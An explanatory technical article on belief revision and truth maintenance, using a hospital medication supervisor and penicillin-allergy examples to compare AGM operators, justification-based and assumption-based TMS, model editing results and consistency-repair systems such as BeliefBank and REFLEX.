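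Even a computable method may be slow. The usual test problem is to decide, given the store, the input p and a sentence q, whether q belongs to the revised beliefs. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision in general as co-NP-complete. Deciding whether q follows from a store in propositional logic is already co-NP-complete without any revision, and the complexity of revision varies with the operator. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob worked out several cases in 1992.

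| Operator | Which worlds it keeps after a conflict | Cost of the test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full meet | All worlds that fit the input | Two questions to a solver |
| Dalal | Those that change the fewest facts | Complete for P^NP[O(log n)] |
| Satoh | Those whose set of changed facts contains no smaller workable set | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Winslett, Forbus (updates) | The nearest ones to each old world separately | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

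For full meet, the solver first checks whether p is consistent with the store. If it is, the solver checks whether q follows from p and the store together; otherwise, it checks whether q follows from p alone.

To apply Dalal's operator, a program must find the smallest number of facts that have to change. It can query the solver on whether some world of the store and some world of the input differ in at most 500 facts, then at most 250 or 750, halving the range each time. With 1,000 facts, this takes about ten queries, plus one more about q. The class P^NP[O(log n)] contains the problems that a fast program can solve when the number of such queries grows only logarithmically with problem size.

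Satoh's operator compares the sets of facts that change rather than their sizes. To show that q belongs to the result, a program must establish that for every candidate world where q is false, there is another candidate that changes less. This "for every … there is" pattern defines the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, and no one knows how to settle the question with a few calls to an ordinary solver.

These are worst cases, and reports on a ward are usually short. Dalal's operator never has to change more facts than the input mentions, so for "takes warfarin" alone the distance is 0 or 1 and no search is needed. But if the designer protects the pharmacology by adding it to every input, the input mentions far more facts and the search is needed again.

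Some lower bounds on running time assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in propositional logic, takes exponential time to solve. These bounds would lose their support if the hypothesis were false. The completeness results in the table don't depend on it, because their proofs translate every problem in a class into a revision problem without assuming how fast either can be solved. They show how hard revision is relative to other problems, and it is still unknown whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

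### Rational revision and true beliefs

The postulates preserve truth when p and every belief in K are true. In that case ¬p is false, so it can't be in K. By Inclusion and Vacuity, K \* p then equals K + p, which contains only what follows from K and p, so every belief in it is true.

But a supervisor needs a revision rule because some belief or input is false, and in that case this argument no longer applies. Suppose the patient in the worked example does take warfarin and is allergic to penicillin. The pharmacist's entry and the pharmacology are both true. Of the 15 results that the postulates allow, 7 still include a false belief, and in 3 of these the supervisor has replaced its true belief in the allergy with a false one.

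More postulates of the same kind wouldn't ensure true beliefs, because they concern only sentences and the logical relations between them. Like a guard, a revision rule gives the same result for two patients with identical records and reports, even if only one of them is allergic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts belief revision, which focuses on consistency, with learning theory, which studies how to reach true beliefs and often uses methods that violate the AGM postulates.

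A hospital can test the choices that the postulates leave to the designer. It can replay past conflicts in which a later investigation established which sentence was true, and count how often the supervisor's ranking would have removed the false sentence and kept the true one.

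## Retracting an output and what was built on it

A revision rule determines which belief the supervisor gives up, but other conclusions may already rest on that belief, and some may have been acted on. For example, a pharmacy may already have an amoxicillin order that relied on a record of no penicillin allergy. Deleting that record leaves the order in place. A search for contradictions won't find the order, because it doesn't contradict an empty allergy field.

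*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong for AI agents that publish software and other products. In one simulated history, an agent verifies a library and stores the result "passed". The library depends on a model, and the model depends on a signing key. Many conversations later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The stored result was true when the agent wrote it, and nobody has contradicted it, but the library would now fail verification.

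Agents that stored separate facts published 62% of the items that were faulty because of something those items depended on. Agents that could see their whole memory still published 25%. The figure fell to 0.3% when the memory also recorded what each result depended on and withdrew results whose dependencies had failed. Clearing every stored result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks.

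### Justifications and labels

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system is the classic program for keeping such records. Doyle later described the idea as tracking which information a program has computed from which other information. Almeida and Casals place it among the practical systems that came before the AGM postulates, and argue that people who implement belief revision can still learn from those systems.

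The system works alongside a reasoner, which here is the supervisor's rule engine. The reasoner draws conclusions and reports each step. The truth maintenance system ignores the content of the sentences and works out which of them to believe, given the steps reported so far. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, describes its main parts:

- A *node* stands for one sentence. Its label is *in* if the system currently believes the sentence and *out* if it doesn't.
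- A *justification* is a recorded reason for a node. It has an *inlist* and an *outlist*, and it is valid when every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out.
- A node is in when it has a valid justification that doesn't depend on the node itself.

The outlist allows default conclusions, such as "no allergy, unless there is evidence of a reaction". A node that is out is merely not believed. If "no penicillin allergy" goes out, the patient isn't necessarily allergic.

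Suppose the learned model extracts "no penicillin allergy" from an admission note. The supervisor then accepts orders for amoxicillin to treat an infection, probenecid to slow the kidneys' removal of amoxicillin, and cefazolin, a related antibiotic, to prevent infection during an operation. The hospital accepts cefazolin if the patient has no penicillin allergy or has taken cefazolin safely before.

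| Node | Inlist | Outlist |
|---|---|---|
| No penicillin allergy | Admission note lists no allergies | Evidence of a penicillin reaction |
| Amoxicillin order | No penicillin allergy; infection | |
| Probenecid order | Amoxicillin order | |
| Cefazolin order (allergy reason) | No penicillin allergy; operation tomorrow | |
| Cefazolin order (history reason) | Took cefazolin safely last year; operation tomorrow | |

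At first there is no evidence of a reaction, so "no penicillin allergy" is in, and so are all three orders. The system picks one valid justification for each node as its current support. Suppose it picks the allergy justification for cefazolin.

### Relabelling after a withdrawal

The patient's sister now tells a pharmacist that penicillin once made the patient's throat swell. "Evidence of a penicillin reaction" goes in, and the system relabels:

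1. The only justification for "no penicillin allergy" is no longer valid, because a node on its outlist is in.
2. The system suspends the label of that node and of every node whose current support runs through it. This includes all three orders.
3. It looks for valid justifications that don't rely on a suspended node. The history reason for cefazolin qualifies, so that order is in again, with new support.
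4. Nothing else qualifies. "No penicillin allergy", the amoxicillin order and the probenecid order all go out.

Deleting only the false finding would have left the orders for amoxicillin and probenecid in place at the pharmacy, but deleting everything derived from the finding would also have cancelled the cefazolin, leaving the patient unprotected against infection during the operation.

The restriction in step 3 prevents circular support. If someone added a rule that a patient with an active amoxicillin order has no penicillin allergy, the finding of no allergy and the order would support each other. Labelling both "in" would then satisfy every justification, even after the sister's report. Hospital records can produce such loops when staff copy one note into the next.

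Nodes that go out keep their justifications, so if the sister turns out to have meant another relative, the system can restore the finding and both orders without repeating any reasoning. But a doctor may have started a different antibiotic in the meantime, so a restored order should go through the supervisor's checks again before it reaches the pharmacy.

### Tracing a contradiction back to its assumptions

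Suppose the sister never calls, and the patient develops hives after the first dose of amoxicillin. Unless there is evidence of another cause, the supervisor concludes that amoxicillin caused the hives. The rule engine marks this conclusion and "no penicillin allergy" as a contradiction.

In Doyle's system, an *assumption* is a node whose current support has something on its outlist. When a contradiction goes in, the system does the following:

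1. It follows the current justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it. Here these are "no penicillin allergy" and "amoxicillin caused the hives".
2. It picks one of them as the culprit, say "no penicillin allergy".
3. It takes a node from the culprit's outlist, "evidence of a penicillin reaction", and adds a justification for it. The new inlist combines the culprit's own inlist with the other assumptions.
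4. It relabels. The evidence node goes in, the culprit goes out and the contradiction disappears.

Tracing narrows the assumptions that could be false to two but doesn't determine which one is. If the system rejected the other assumption, it would conclude that something else caused the hives and leave the amoxicillin order in force. The system needs a ranking to choose between them, just as it does for revision.

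Tracing also takes less work than undoing the most recent decision first. De Kleer gives a puzzle with three variables, each with two possible values, and a slow calculation for each value. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 of these calculations, and undoing the latest choice first takes 14. A program that stores each result with the choices it depends on needs only 6, one for each value.

### Keeping rival assumptions side by side

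Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it can't easily compare what follows if the note is right with what follows if the sister is right. De Kleer's assumption-based version labels each node with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Let N be the assumption that the note is reliable, C that the record of last year's cefazolin is reliable, and S that the sister's report is reliable. If the infection and the operation are certain, the labels are:

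- Amoxicillin: {N}
- Probenecid: {N}
- Cefazolin: {N}, {C}

A set of assumptions belongs in a node's label if it is consistent, implies the node when combined with the recorded justifications, and needs every one of its assumptions to do so. A program can then tell whether a node follows from given assumptions by checking whether they include one of the sets in the node's label. Retracting N leaves {C, S}, which includes {C} but not {N}, so the program keeps the cefazolin order and withdraws the other two without relabelling any node.

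N and S contradict each other, so the system records {N, S} as a *nogood*, a combination that no label may contain. It doesn't have to choose between them. Cefazolin is acceptable under both {N, C} and {S, C}, but amoxicillin is acceptable only under {N, C}. A supervisor could therefore let the cefazolin go ahead and hold the amoxicillin while someone investigates.

The drawback is that n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible sets, which is more than a billion when n is 30, and labels can become very long. A designer can limit this by treating only the facts that are seriously in doubt as assumptions.

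### Dependencies that nobody declared

Both systems rely on the reasoner to report every dependency. A rule engine can do this, but a language model that reads forty sentences and proposes an order doesn't reliably report which sentences it used. According to *MemShift* (2026), a log of what a program read only approximates what its result depends on.

Wang, Wu and colleagues' system, Tether, has a language model record each result's dependencies as it stores the result. When the relevant relations appeared in the same conversation as the result, Tether recovered 99.8% of the true links. When they appeared in separate conversations, the share of faulty items that the agent published rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

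*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, StateGraph, which looks for dependencies in past conversations. It uses a language model to judge whether a conclusion would still hold if one premise failed and all the other evidence stayed the same. If it wouldn't, StateGraph withdraws the conclusion when the premise fails, unless independent support turns up later. If the premise only contributes to the support, StateGraph marks the conclusion as uncertain instead.

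The researchers compared StateGraph with their own version of an earlier memory system. StateGraph was better at finding affected conclusions, by 6.9 percentage points one step from the changed fact and by 26.0 points at three or more steps. The researchers wrote all 50 test cases themselves, so the size of the lead may not carry over to real records, but it makes sense that tracing links helps most with distant consequences.

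*TRACE* (2026), which also has models propose and verify dependencies, warns that this isn't guaranteed to find them all. A missing link leaves an unsupported order in force, and a false link causes an unnecessary check. A medication supervisor should therefore record doubtful links too, but a doubtful link should lead it to recheck the order, not cancel it.

### Attacking a conclusion or the step that led to it

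The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of *defeater*, a reason to give up a conclusion. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, as the sister's report is for "no penicillin allergy". An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose the hospital discovers that its admission form fills in "no allergies" automatically. The patient may well have no allergy, but the form is no longer a reason to think so.

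*Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter on Pollock's reasoning program OSCAR, attaches defeaters to the links between nodes. Evidence can rebut a premise but can't undercut it, because no inference led to it. Each premise and rule has a strength between 0 and 1, and the program combines them as follows:

- A link is as strong as the weakest of its rule and its premises.
- A conclusion is as strong as its strongest undefeated link.
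- A defeater defeats a link, reducing it to 0, if it is at least as strong as one of the link's premises.

Suppose the admission note has strength 0.8, the record of last year's cefazolin has 0.7, every rule has 0.9, and the infection and the operation are certain. "No penicillin allergy" then has strength 0.8. So does the cefazolin order, because its allergy reason is stronger than its history reason. If the discovery about the form has strength 0.85, it defeats the link from the note. "No penicillin allergy" and amoxicillin then fall to 0, and cefazolin falls to 0.7, the strength of its history reason.

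If the discovery had strength 0.79, amoxicillin would keep its full 0.8, even though the doubt would be almost as strong as the evidence for it. A hospital that used such a scheme would need a separate way to flag near misses.

### Exceptions that never settle

Nada Amin, who wrote *reviser*, has another Lean project, *defeater*, in which Lean checks exceptions to default rules. Each exception specifies the rule it switches off, a trigger, and any facts that cancel the exception. It comes with a proof that, in a fixed description of the world, the rule's conclusion is false whenever the trigger holds and nothing cancels the exception. In the demonstration, the program is given the fact that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. It retracts that conclusion when given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, and restores it when given the fact that Tweety has a rocket.

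Amin proved that every conclusion is true if the recorded facts are true and every rule still switched on is valid. The certified exceptions meet the second condition only if they cover every invalid rule. If nobody has written an exception for kidney failure, a dose rule that is wrong for those patients stays on, and Lean does not flag the error.

The project has two versions. In one, only recorded facts can trigger an exception, and the conclusions stop changing once no new facts or exceptions arrive. In the other, conclusions from the previous round can also trigger exceptions. Amin proved that the conclusions in this version can alternate forever. The simplest case is a rule that derives y and has an exception triggered by y. The program concludes y in round 0, drops it in round 1, and concludes it again in round 2.

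The same can happen with two rules. Suppose an infection is a reason to accept clarithromycin, high cholesterol is a reason to accept simvastatin, and accepting either drug is an exception to the rule for the other. The supervisor accepts both drugs in round 0. This triggers both exceptions in round 1, so it withdraws both drugs. In round 2, neither exception applies, so it accepts both again. The supervisor accepts the dangerous pair in every even round and never settles on a single drug.

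Other systems handle this pair differently. If each drug is on the other's outlist, Doyle's system labels one drug in and the other out, but the justifications don't determine which. OSCAR considers every consistent way of assigning strengths and accepts only what survives in all of them, so if the two are equally strong it accepts neither. OSCAR's answer seems best for a medication supervisor, provided a pharmacist then sees both orders. A rule that defeats its own conclusion has no stable labelling in Doyle's system either. De Kleer notes that such loops can keep the program running forever and that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

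### Keeping a premise but forbidding its use

A supervisor may need to keep a withdrawn premise but prevent some steps from using it. For example, an auditor's program should be able to use the withdrawn "no penicillin allergy" finding to explain why the supervisor accepted amoxicillin on Monday, but a program that checks Tuesday's orders should not be able to use it.

In *Governed Deduction*, Shu and Lin (2026) write this permission as admit(p, τ, S), which is 1 if the step τ may use premise p in state S, and 0 otherwise. A step can go ahead only if each of its premises is on record and admitted. They point out that this allows no new kind of deduction, because an ordinary rule with the permission as an extra condition gives the same results. They wanted to know whether a learned classifier could apply the permissions correctly.

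The dataset contains 4,461 pairs of cases built from a collection of database queries with access policies. Both cases in a pair had the same query and policy, but a permitted user ran the query in one and a forbidden user ran it in the other. A classifier given all the information got 99.19% of the test cases right, but one given only the attempted step, without the policy, got 100%. The permitted user was called "User_1" in every pair, so a classifier could get the answer from the name alone.

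Shu and Lin then shuffled the user names consistently within each case. All the classifiers permitted everything and fell to 50% on the 1,856 test cases, while a program that applied the policy directly still scored 100%. The classifiers were simple linear models that counted words and word pairs, and a modern language model might do much better. But when a program can already apply the policy, there is little reason to have a learned system guess the result. The test also shows that a high score can mislead people who evaluate a learned supervisor, since the 99.19% would have looked like success without the second classifier.

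### Removing a rule when conclusions are uncertain

People often choose rule-based systems because they can add or remove one rule without rewriting the rest. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013, written in the 1980s) distinguishes two versions of this claim. Rules are *syntactically modular* if the program still runs after such a change, and *semantically modular* if the remaining rules are still correct. Strict deductive rules are modular in both senses. For example, "parallel lines do not meet" stays true whatever other rules the system contains. Rules about probabilities are usually only syntactically modular.

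Heckerman and Horvitz examined the method used in MYCIN, an early medical expert system. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 that represented how much the evidence changed belief in a hypothesis, regardless of what else the system knew.

They give an example with three urns. One contains equal numbers of white and black balls, another only white, and the third only black. Somebody picks an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. How strongly does a black ball support the hypothesis H that the chosen urn is the mixed one?

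- *As the first draw.* Under H, the chance of black is 1/2. If H is false, the urn is equally likely to be all white or all black, so the chance is again 1/2. The black ball is no evidence either way, and the certainty factor is 0.
- *After a white ball.* The all-black urn is now impossible. The chance of black is 1/2 under H and 0 otherwise, so the black ball proves H and the certainty factor is 1.

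No single factor is right for the rule "if black, then mixed urn". Under reasonable conditions on how evidence combines, a fixed factor is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that this independence rarely holds in practice, in part because most problems have more than two competing hypotheses.

Withdrawing a finding can change conclusions that it never supported. In an invented case, 10% of patients on amoxicillin are allergic to it and, independently, 10% have a certain virus. The allergy and the virus each always cause a rash, and nothing else does. The chance of a rash is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so a patient with a rash has a 0.10/0.19, or 53%, chance of being allergic. If a test then confirms the virus, the chance of an allergy drops back to 10%, because the virus already explains the rash.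 If that test result is later withdrawn, the chance of an allergy returns to 53%.

Suppose the laboratory withdraws the virus result after finding that it mixed up two samples. The chance of an allergy should go back up to 53%. A truth maintenance system that checks only the conclusions the virus result supported would leave the chance too low, because the result was evidence against an allergy.

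Heckerman and Horvitz recommend *influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect related facts. Each fact has a table of its probabilities given the facts that point to it. When someone adds or removes a fact, only the tables whose incoming arrows change need new probabilities. The program then recomputes the conclusions from the whole diagram. But a table doubles in size with each yes-or-no fact that points to it, so someone has to supply many probabilities.

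### Editing the model instead

A hospital might prefer to correct the learned model itself. *Model editing* changes some of a trained model's *weights*, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Tazocin, a brand of antibiotic, contains no penicillin, and an edit corrects that answer. The model should then also stop proposing Tazocin for patients with a penicillin allergy, but its weights contain no list of justifications for tracing that consequence.

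*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 unsolved problems with the method. Often nobody can determine what else should change after an edit. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. It is also unclear why a little training on one answer should activate any general process for revising beliefs. For a clear standard, Hase and colleagues trained a language model on artificial text and calculated what an ideal probabilistic reasoner would believe after each edit. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal ones.

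Later tests use RippleEdits, a set of questions about the consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three editing methods, including its own, on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact in other words | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| A logical consequence of the edited fact | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
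| A fact that combines the edit with another fact about the new answer | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| A fact that reaches the new answer from a different subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A fact about the same subject that should not change | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The two better methods changed the fact however the question was worded, but they updated only about a fifth to a quarter of its logical consequences. They also got wrong 40% to 50% of the questions whose answers should have stayed the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tests models that fill in text in any order, found similar problems. Successful edits scored 33% on logical consequences in one model and 50% in another, but these figures come from only nine and eight edits.

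Some of the successes may also be superficial. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers about consequences appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original RippleEdits study found that including the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. Facts about individual patients change daily, so it is much better to correct them in a store with recorded dependencies than in the model's weights.

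### What retraction can't undo

Retracting a message doesn't erase it from the doctor's memory or undo a dose already given. If the patient took amoxicillin before the sister called, the supervisor has to tell a nurse to watch for a reaction.

The record of a dose the patient has already taken must stay even when the order for it is retracted. Otherwise the nurse has no reason to watch the patient, and later dose totals will be too low. In Doyle's system, the designer has to use the nurse's entry as the justification for "took amoxicillin at noon". If the order is the only justification, the system will retract the record of the dose along with the order.

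A system should also keep the beliefs it withdraws. Wang, Liu and colleagues' *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that keeps superseded records available for questions about the past. The system also passes changes on to dependent records. When the researchers turned off this propagation, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

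Schwartz (2014), in *Dynamic Reasoning Systems*, gives each belief a time stamp and a "from-list" that identifies the premises and rule behind it. When a contradiction appears, the program marks beliefs as disbelieved instead of deleting them. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends also keeping the source and version behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unfinished. To make a medication supervisor's retractions auditable, the hospital would need to record:

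- the exact version of every premise and rule behind each output, including alternative reasons that weren't the current support;
- when each belief went in or out, and which event caused the change;
- whether the output had already taken effect, who had received it, and what anyone did about it afterwards;
- any checks that are still outstanding.

With these records, an auditor can reconstruct why the supervisor cancelled the amoxicillin and kept the cefazolin. The records won't show dependencies that nobody wrote down. To look for those, the auditor can withdraw a premise in a copy of the store and compare the orders the supervisor cancels with the ones a pharmacist would cancel.

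## Correcting a language model's answers with an outside belief store

Facts about patients are easier to correct in a store than in a model's weights. But if the store is filled with a language model's own answers, some of them will contradict each other. A solver can settle these conflicts by searching for the changes that make the answers agree with the lowest total penalty.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built an early system of this kind, *BeliefBank*. It queries a language model with yes-or-no questions, stores each answer with the model's confidence in it, and applies rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". In one case, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which a rule forbids. Rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, because the model had also answered that a pine is a tree. The program therefore rejected "vertebrate", which changed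 the stored answer but not the model.

### The cheapest repair

Finding this repair is a *weighted MaxSAT* problem (SAT is short for "satisfiability"). Each answer *i* has a weight cᵢ, which is the cost of flipping it from true to false or from false to true. Each rule *j* has a weight wⱼ, which is the cost of leaving it broken. The solver chooses truth values that minimise

(sum of cᵢ over the flipped answers) + (sum of wⱼ over the broken rules).

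A hard rule has infinite weight, so the solver never breaks it. BeliefBank's rules have finite weights, and the program scales the model's confidences to balance them against the rules.

Suppose the hospital's supervisor keeps a store like this, and the learned model has given the three answers below. Under a hard rule, they can't all be true.

| Answer | Cost of flipping it | The store after flipping only this answer |
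|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | 0.6 | No allergy; amoxicillin is a penicillin and is safe |
| Amoxicillin is safe for this patient | 0.7 | Allergy; amoxicillin is a penicillin and is not safe |
| Amoxicillin is a penicillin | 0.95 | Allergy; amoxicillin is not a penicillin and is safe |

Flipping one answer is enough to make the store consistent, and flipping any two would carry a total penalty of at least 1.3. The repair with the lowest penalty flips the answer about the allergy. The repaired store permits amoxicillin for a patient who may be allergic. If the patient is allergic, two of the three answers were right before the repair and only one is right after it.

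The repair also discards uncertainty. If we treat the weights as independent probabilities and exclude the forbidden combination, the chance of an allergy is still (0.6 − 0.399) / (1 − 0.399), or about 33%, but the store records only "not allergic".

The hospital could protect the allergy by fixing it as true. The repair with the lowest penalty would then flip "safe", and the supervisor would block the order. Protecting only the pharmacology wouldn't help, because flipping the allergy would still carry the lowest penalty. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, used protection to add outside information. Their system, ConCoRD, fixed a sentence from a reference text as true and chose the model's candidate answer that fitted it best. But a protected allergy label would stay in place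 even if it were false.

Recalibrating the confidences is another option, but it can change the result only if it changes the order of the three weights. REFLEX, a later system by Kassner's group, converts each confidence c into e^(9(c − 1)), because its model's raw scores cluster near 0 and 1. The weights in the example become 0.027 for the allergy, 0.067 for "safe" and 0.638 for the pharmacology. Their order is unchanged, so the solver still flips the allergy.

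The formula does matter when several weak answers oppose a strong one. Two answers at 0.6 outweigh one at 0.95 before the conversion, but it takes 24 of them afterward. In a similar case, BeliefBank's model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but many weak rules suggested that it is (rats have tails and catch mice), and together they made the solver flip the answer.

To change the result for the allergy, the hospital would have to recalibrate each kind of statement separately. Suppose it checks past cases and finds that the model's allergy statements at 0.6 are right 80% of the time, while its safety statements at 0.7 are right 65% of the time. With weights of 0.8 and 0.65, the solver flips "safe". But since most penicillin allergy labels are false, an accurate weight for an old label could be low, and the solver would then remove the label more readily. The weights reflect how likely an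 answer is to be true, not how much harm a mistake would do, so the supervisor would do better to hold the order and ask a pharmacist.

### Consistency and accuracy in the early experiments

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank with Macaw, a question-answering model that is tiny by current standards, on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. They selected most of the 2,612 rules by hand from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The rest, which make categories such as "bird" and "fish" mutually exclusive, came from ConceptNet and the dictionary database WordNet. They also tried giving the model three of its earlier answers before each new question.

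Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the same kind of questions. ConCoRD uses a second model to predict whether one answer implies or contradicts another, instead of relying on a fixed list of rules.

In *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), the language model supplies the rules as well. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the paper's system, REFLEX, prompts the model for statements that would together imply that option, then for statements that would imply those, and so on. It also prompts the model to accept or reject each statement and each rule. The statements and rules form a network with more than 350 nodes per question on average, which a solver repairs in under a millisecond. The model was Entailer, with 11 billion parameters, and the questions came from three existing datasets.

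For one question, the model answered that heating ice does not leave a puddle. But it also answered that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. The solver reversed the first answer, which made it correct.

The table lists accuracy and consistency separately. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. A rule applies if the answers satisfy its "if" part. For REFLEX, accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. For the other systems, it is an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts.

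| System | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, solver only | 69.3 → 85.8 | 72.5 → 96.0 |
| BeliefBank, solver and relevant reminders | 69.3 → 86.6 | 72.5 → 97.0 |
| BeliefBank, random reminders about the same subject, no solver | 69.3 → 77.8 | 72.5 → 72.3 |
| ConCoRD, rules estimated by a model | 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| ConCoRD's solver with BeliefBank's rules | 83.1 → 86.2 | 83.5 → 93.4 |
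| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 79.4 → 79.9 | 87.0 → 96.1 |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 74.0 → 75.0 | 88.2 → 95.9 |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 80.2 → 80.0 | 85.7 → 96.6 |

BeliefBank's solver greatly improved both measures, but the test favoured it. Macaw recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that exclude categories are well suited to removing such claims. The researchers also labelled only some statements by hand and derived the other labels with the same rules the solver enforced. If a rule was wrong about an animal, the label could be wrong too, and the solver would be scored as correct for matching it.

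Random reminders raised accuracy by 8.5 points and left consistency almost unchanged. In ConCoRD's test, BeliefBank's rules gave slightly more consistent answers than the estimated rules, but accuracy was 5 points lower. With a larger version of Macaw, BeliefBank's rules did worse on both measures. Accuracy may have been lower because even a true rule spreads a mistake when it is applied to a false answer.

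REFLEX made its answers much more consistent, but its accuracy changed by the equivalent of only two to five questions per dataset. Since the beliefs and the rules came from the same model, they could share its mistakes. For example, the model gave high confidence to two false statements, that river deltas are water reservoirs and that water reservoirs can always provide fresh water. It had correctly rated as false the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but the solver flipped that answer to make it consistent with the other two.

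### Whether the model's rules are precise enough

In the lecture slides *Summary of "Language Models with Rationality" (REFLEX system)* (2023), Schubert credits REFLEX with a major gain in consistency but argues that its statements are too imprecise for reliable reasoning. For example, "Giraffes give live birth" should be "when a giraffe gives birth, it gives live birth", and "Heating ice will leave a puddle" is false of dry ice. Vague statements can also lead to bad inferences when combined. From "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

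Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. Missing rules and false beliefs each contributed to about 30% of these errors, while incorrect rules and ambiguous statements each contributed to about 10%. Imprecision therefore wasn't the main cause of wrong answers in this small sample. But the sample excludes right answers that REFLEX reached through bad rules, which matter if a doctor will read the reasoning. ConCoRD's results also suggest that collecting rules by hand wouldn't solve the problem, since people also write imprecise rules such as "dogs have tails".

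Schubert also objects that REFLEX relies on exactly one option being correct. On a ward, two antibiotics may both be acceptable, or neither. When Kassner and colleagues withheld that rule from the solver, consistency on a development set fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%. They reported no accuracy figure for this test, so it doesn't answer the objection as it applies to accuracy.

### When consistency is evidence of accuracy

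If the rules are true, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false. How strongly the absence of contradictions supports the answers depends on q, the probability that a set of answers with at least one error passes all the checks. A fully correct set always passes, so passing multiplies the odds that every answer is correct by 1/q. If q is 0.2, even odds become 5 to 1. But if a solver has already changed the answers to satisfy the rules, q is 1 and passing is no evidence that they are correct.

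Greater consistency is therefore evidence of greater accuracy when errors tend to break the rules and nobody has adjusted the answers to fit them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested forecasts with and without such adjustment in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They asked language models to forecast real events and checked the forecasts against ten rules of probability. A forecaster breaks one of these rules if, for example, it gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the same election. More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but other rules gave little signal.

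They then built a forecaster that adjusted its predictions to remove such conflicts. It became more consistent on the rules it had optimised for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A hospital could likewise compare models by the contradictions in their raw answers, but it would lose that information if it looked only at the repaired store.

Consistency is also weak evidence of correctness when a model keeps making the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats, perhaps in different words, every time it answers the question. The paper tests for this using the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples. Comparing the samples can't expose such an error, and a belief store that set its weights by their agreement would give the error its highest weight.

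People can be consistently wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), human judgements about the gender of blog authors were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test set. The paper's method trains a model without human labels by searching for answers that are consistent and predict each other well. It did no better than chance when the "right" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about what makes a poem good pointed to that preference.

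A coherent set of answers can also reflect something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to get true answers from a model without reliable human labels. Given political statements to sort by factual correctness, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method was reliable across the paper's tests. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) proposes ways to repair contradictions but reports no effective method that also ensures the answers agree with reality.

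### Newer stores and newer models

Later systems have changed what the store contains and how corrections enter it. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent memory that keeps probabilities instead of settled conclusions. In the penicillin example, a store like this could keep the 33% chance of an allergy, and the supervisor could hold the order because of it. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) describes Kumiho (2026), an agent memory that follows the AGM approach to belief revision. Another approach, LoCo-LMs (2025), uses no store. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), it trains the model itself to give answers that satisfy the rules. A good score on those rules is then weaker evidence of accuracy, because the model was trained to achieve it.

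In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a belief store that accepts a user's correction if its confidence in the existing belief is below 0.75 or if a separate document collection supports the correction. Otherwise, it keeps the belief and logs the refusal. In a test with a very small model and 60 facts, the store accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false corrections. Under this rule, anyone could overwrite a patient's allergy stored with a confidence of 0.6, even if the documents confirmed the allergy.

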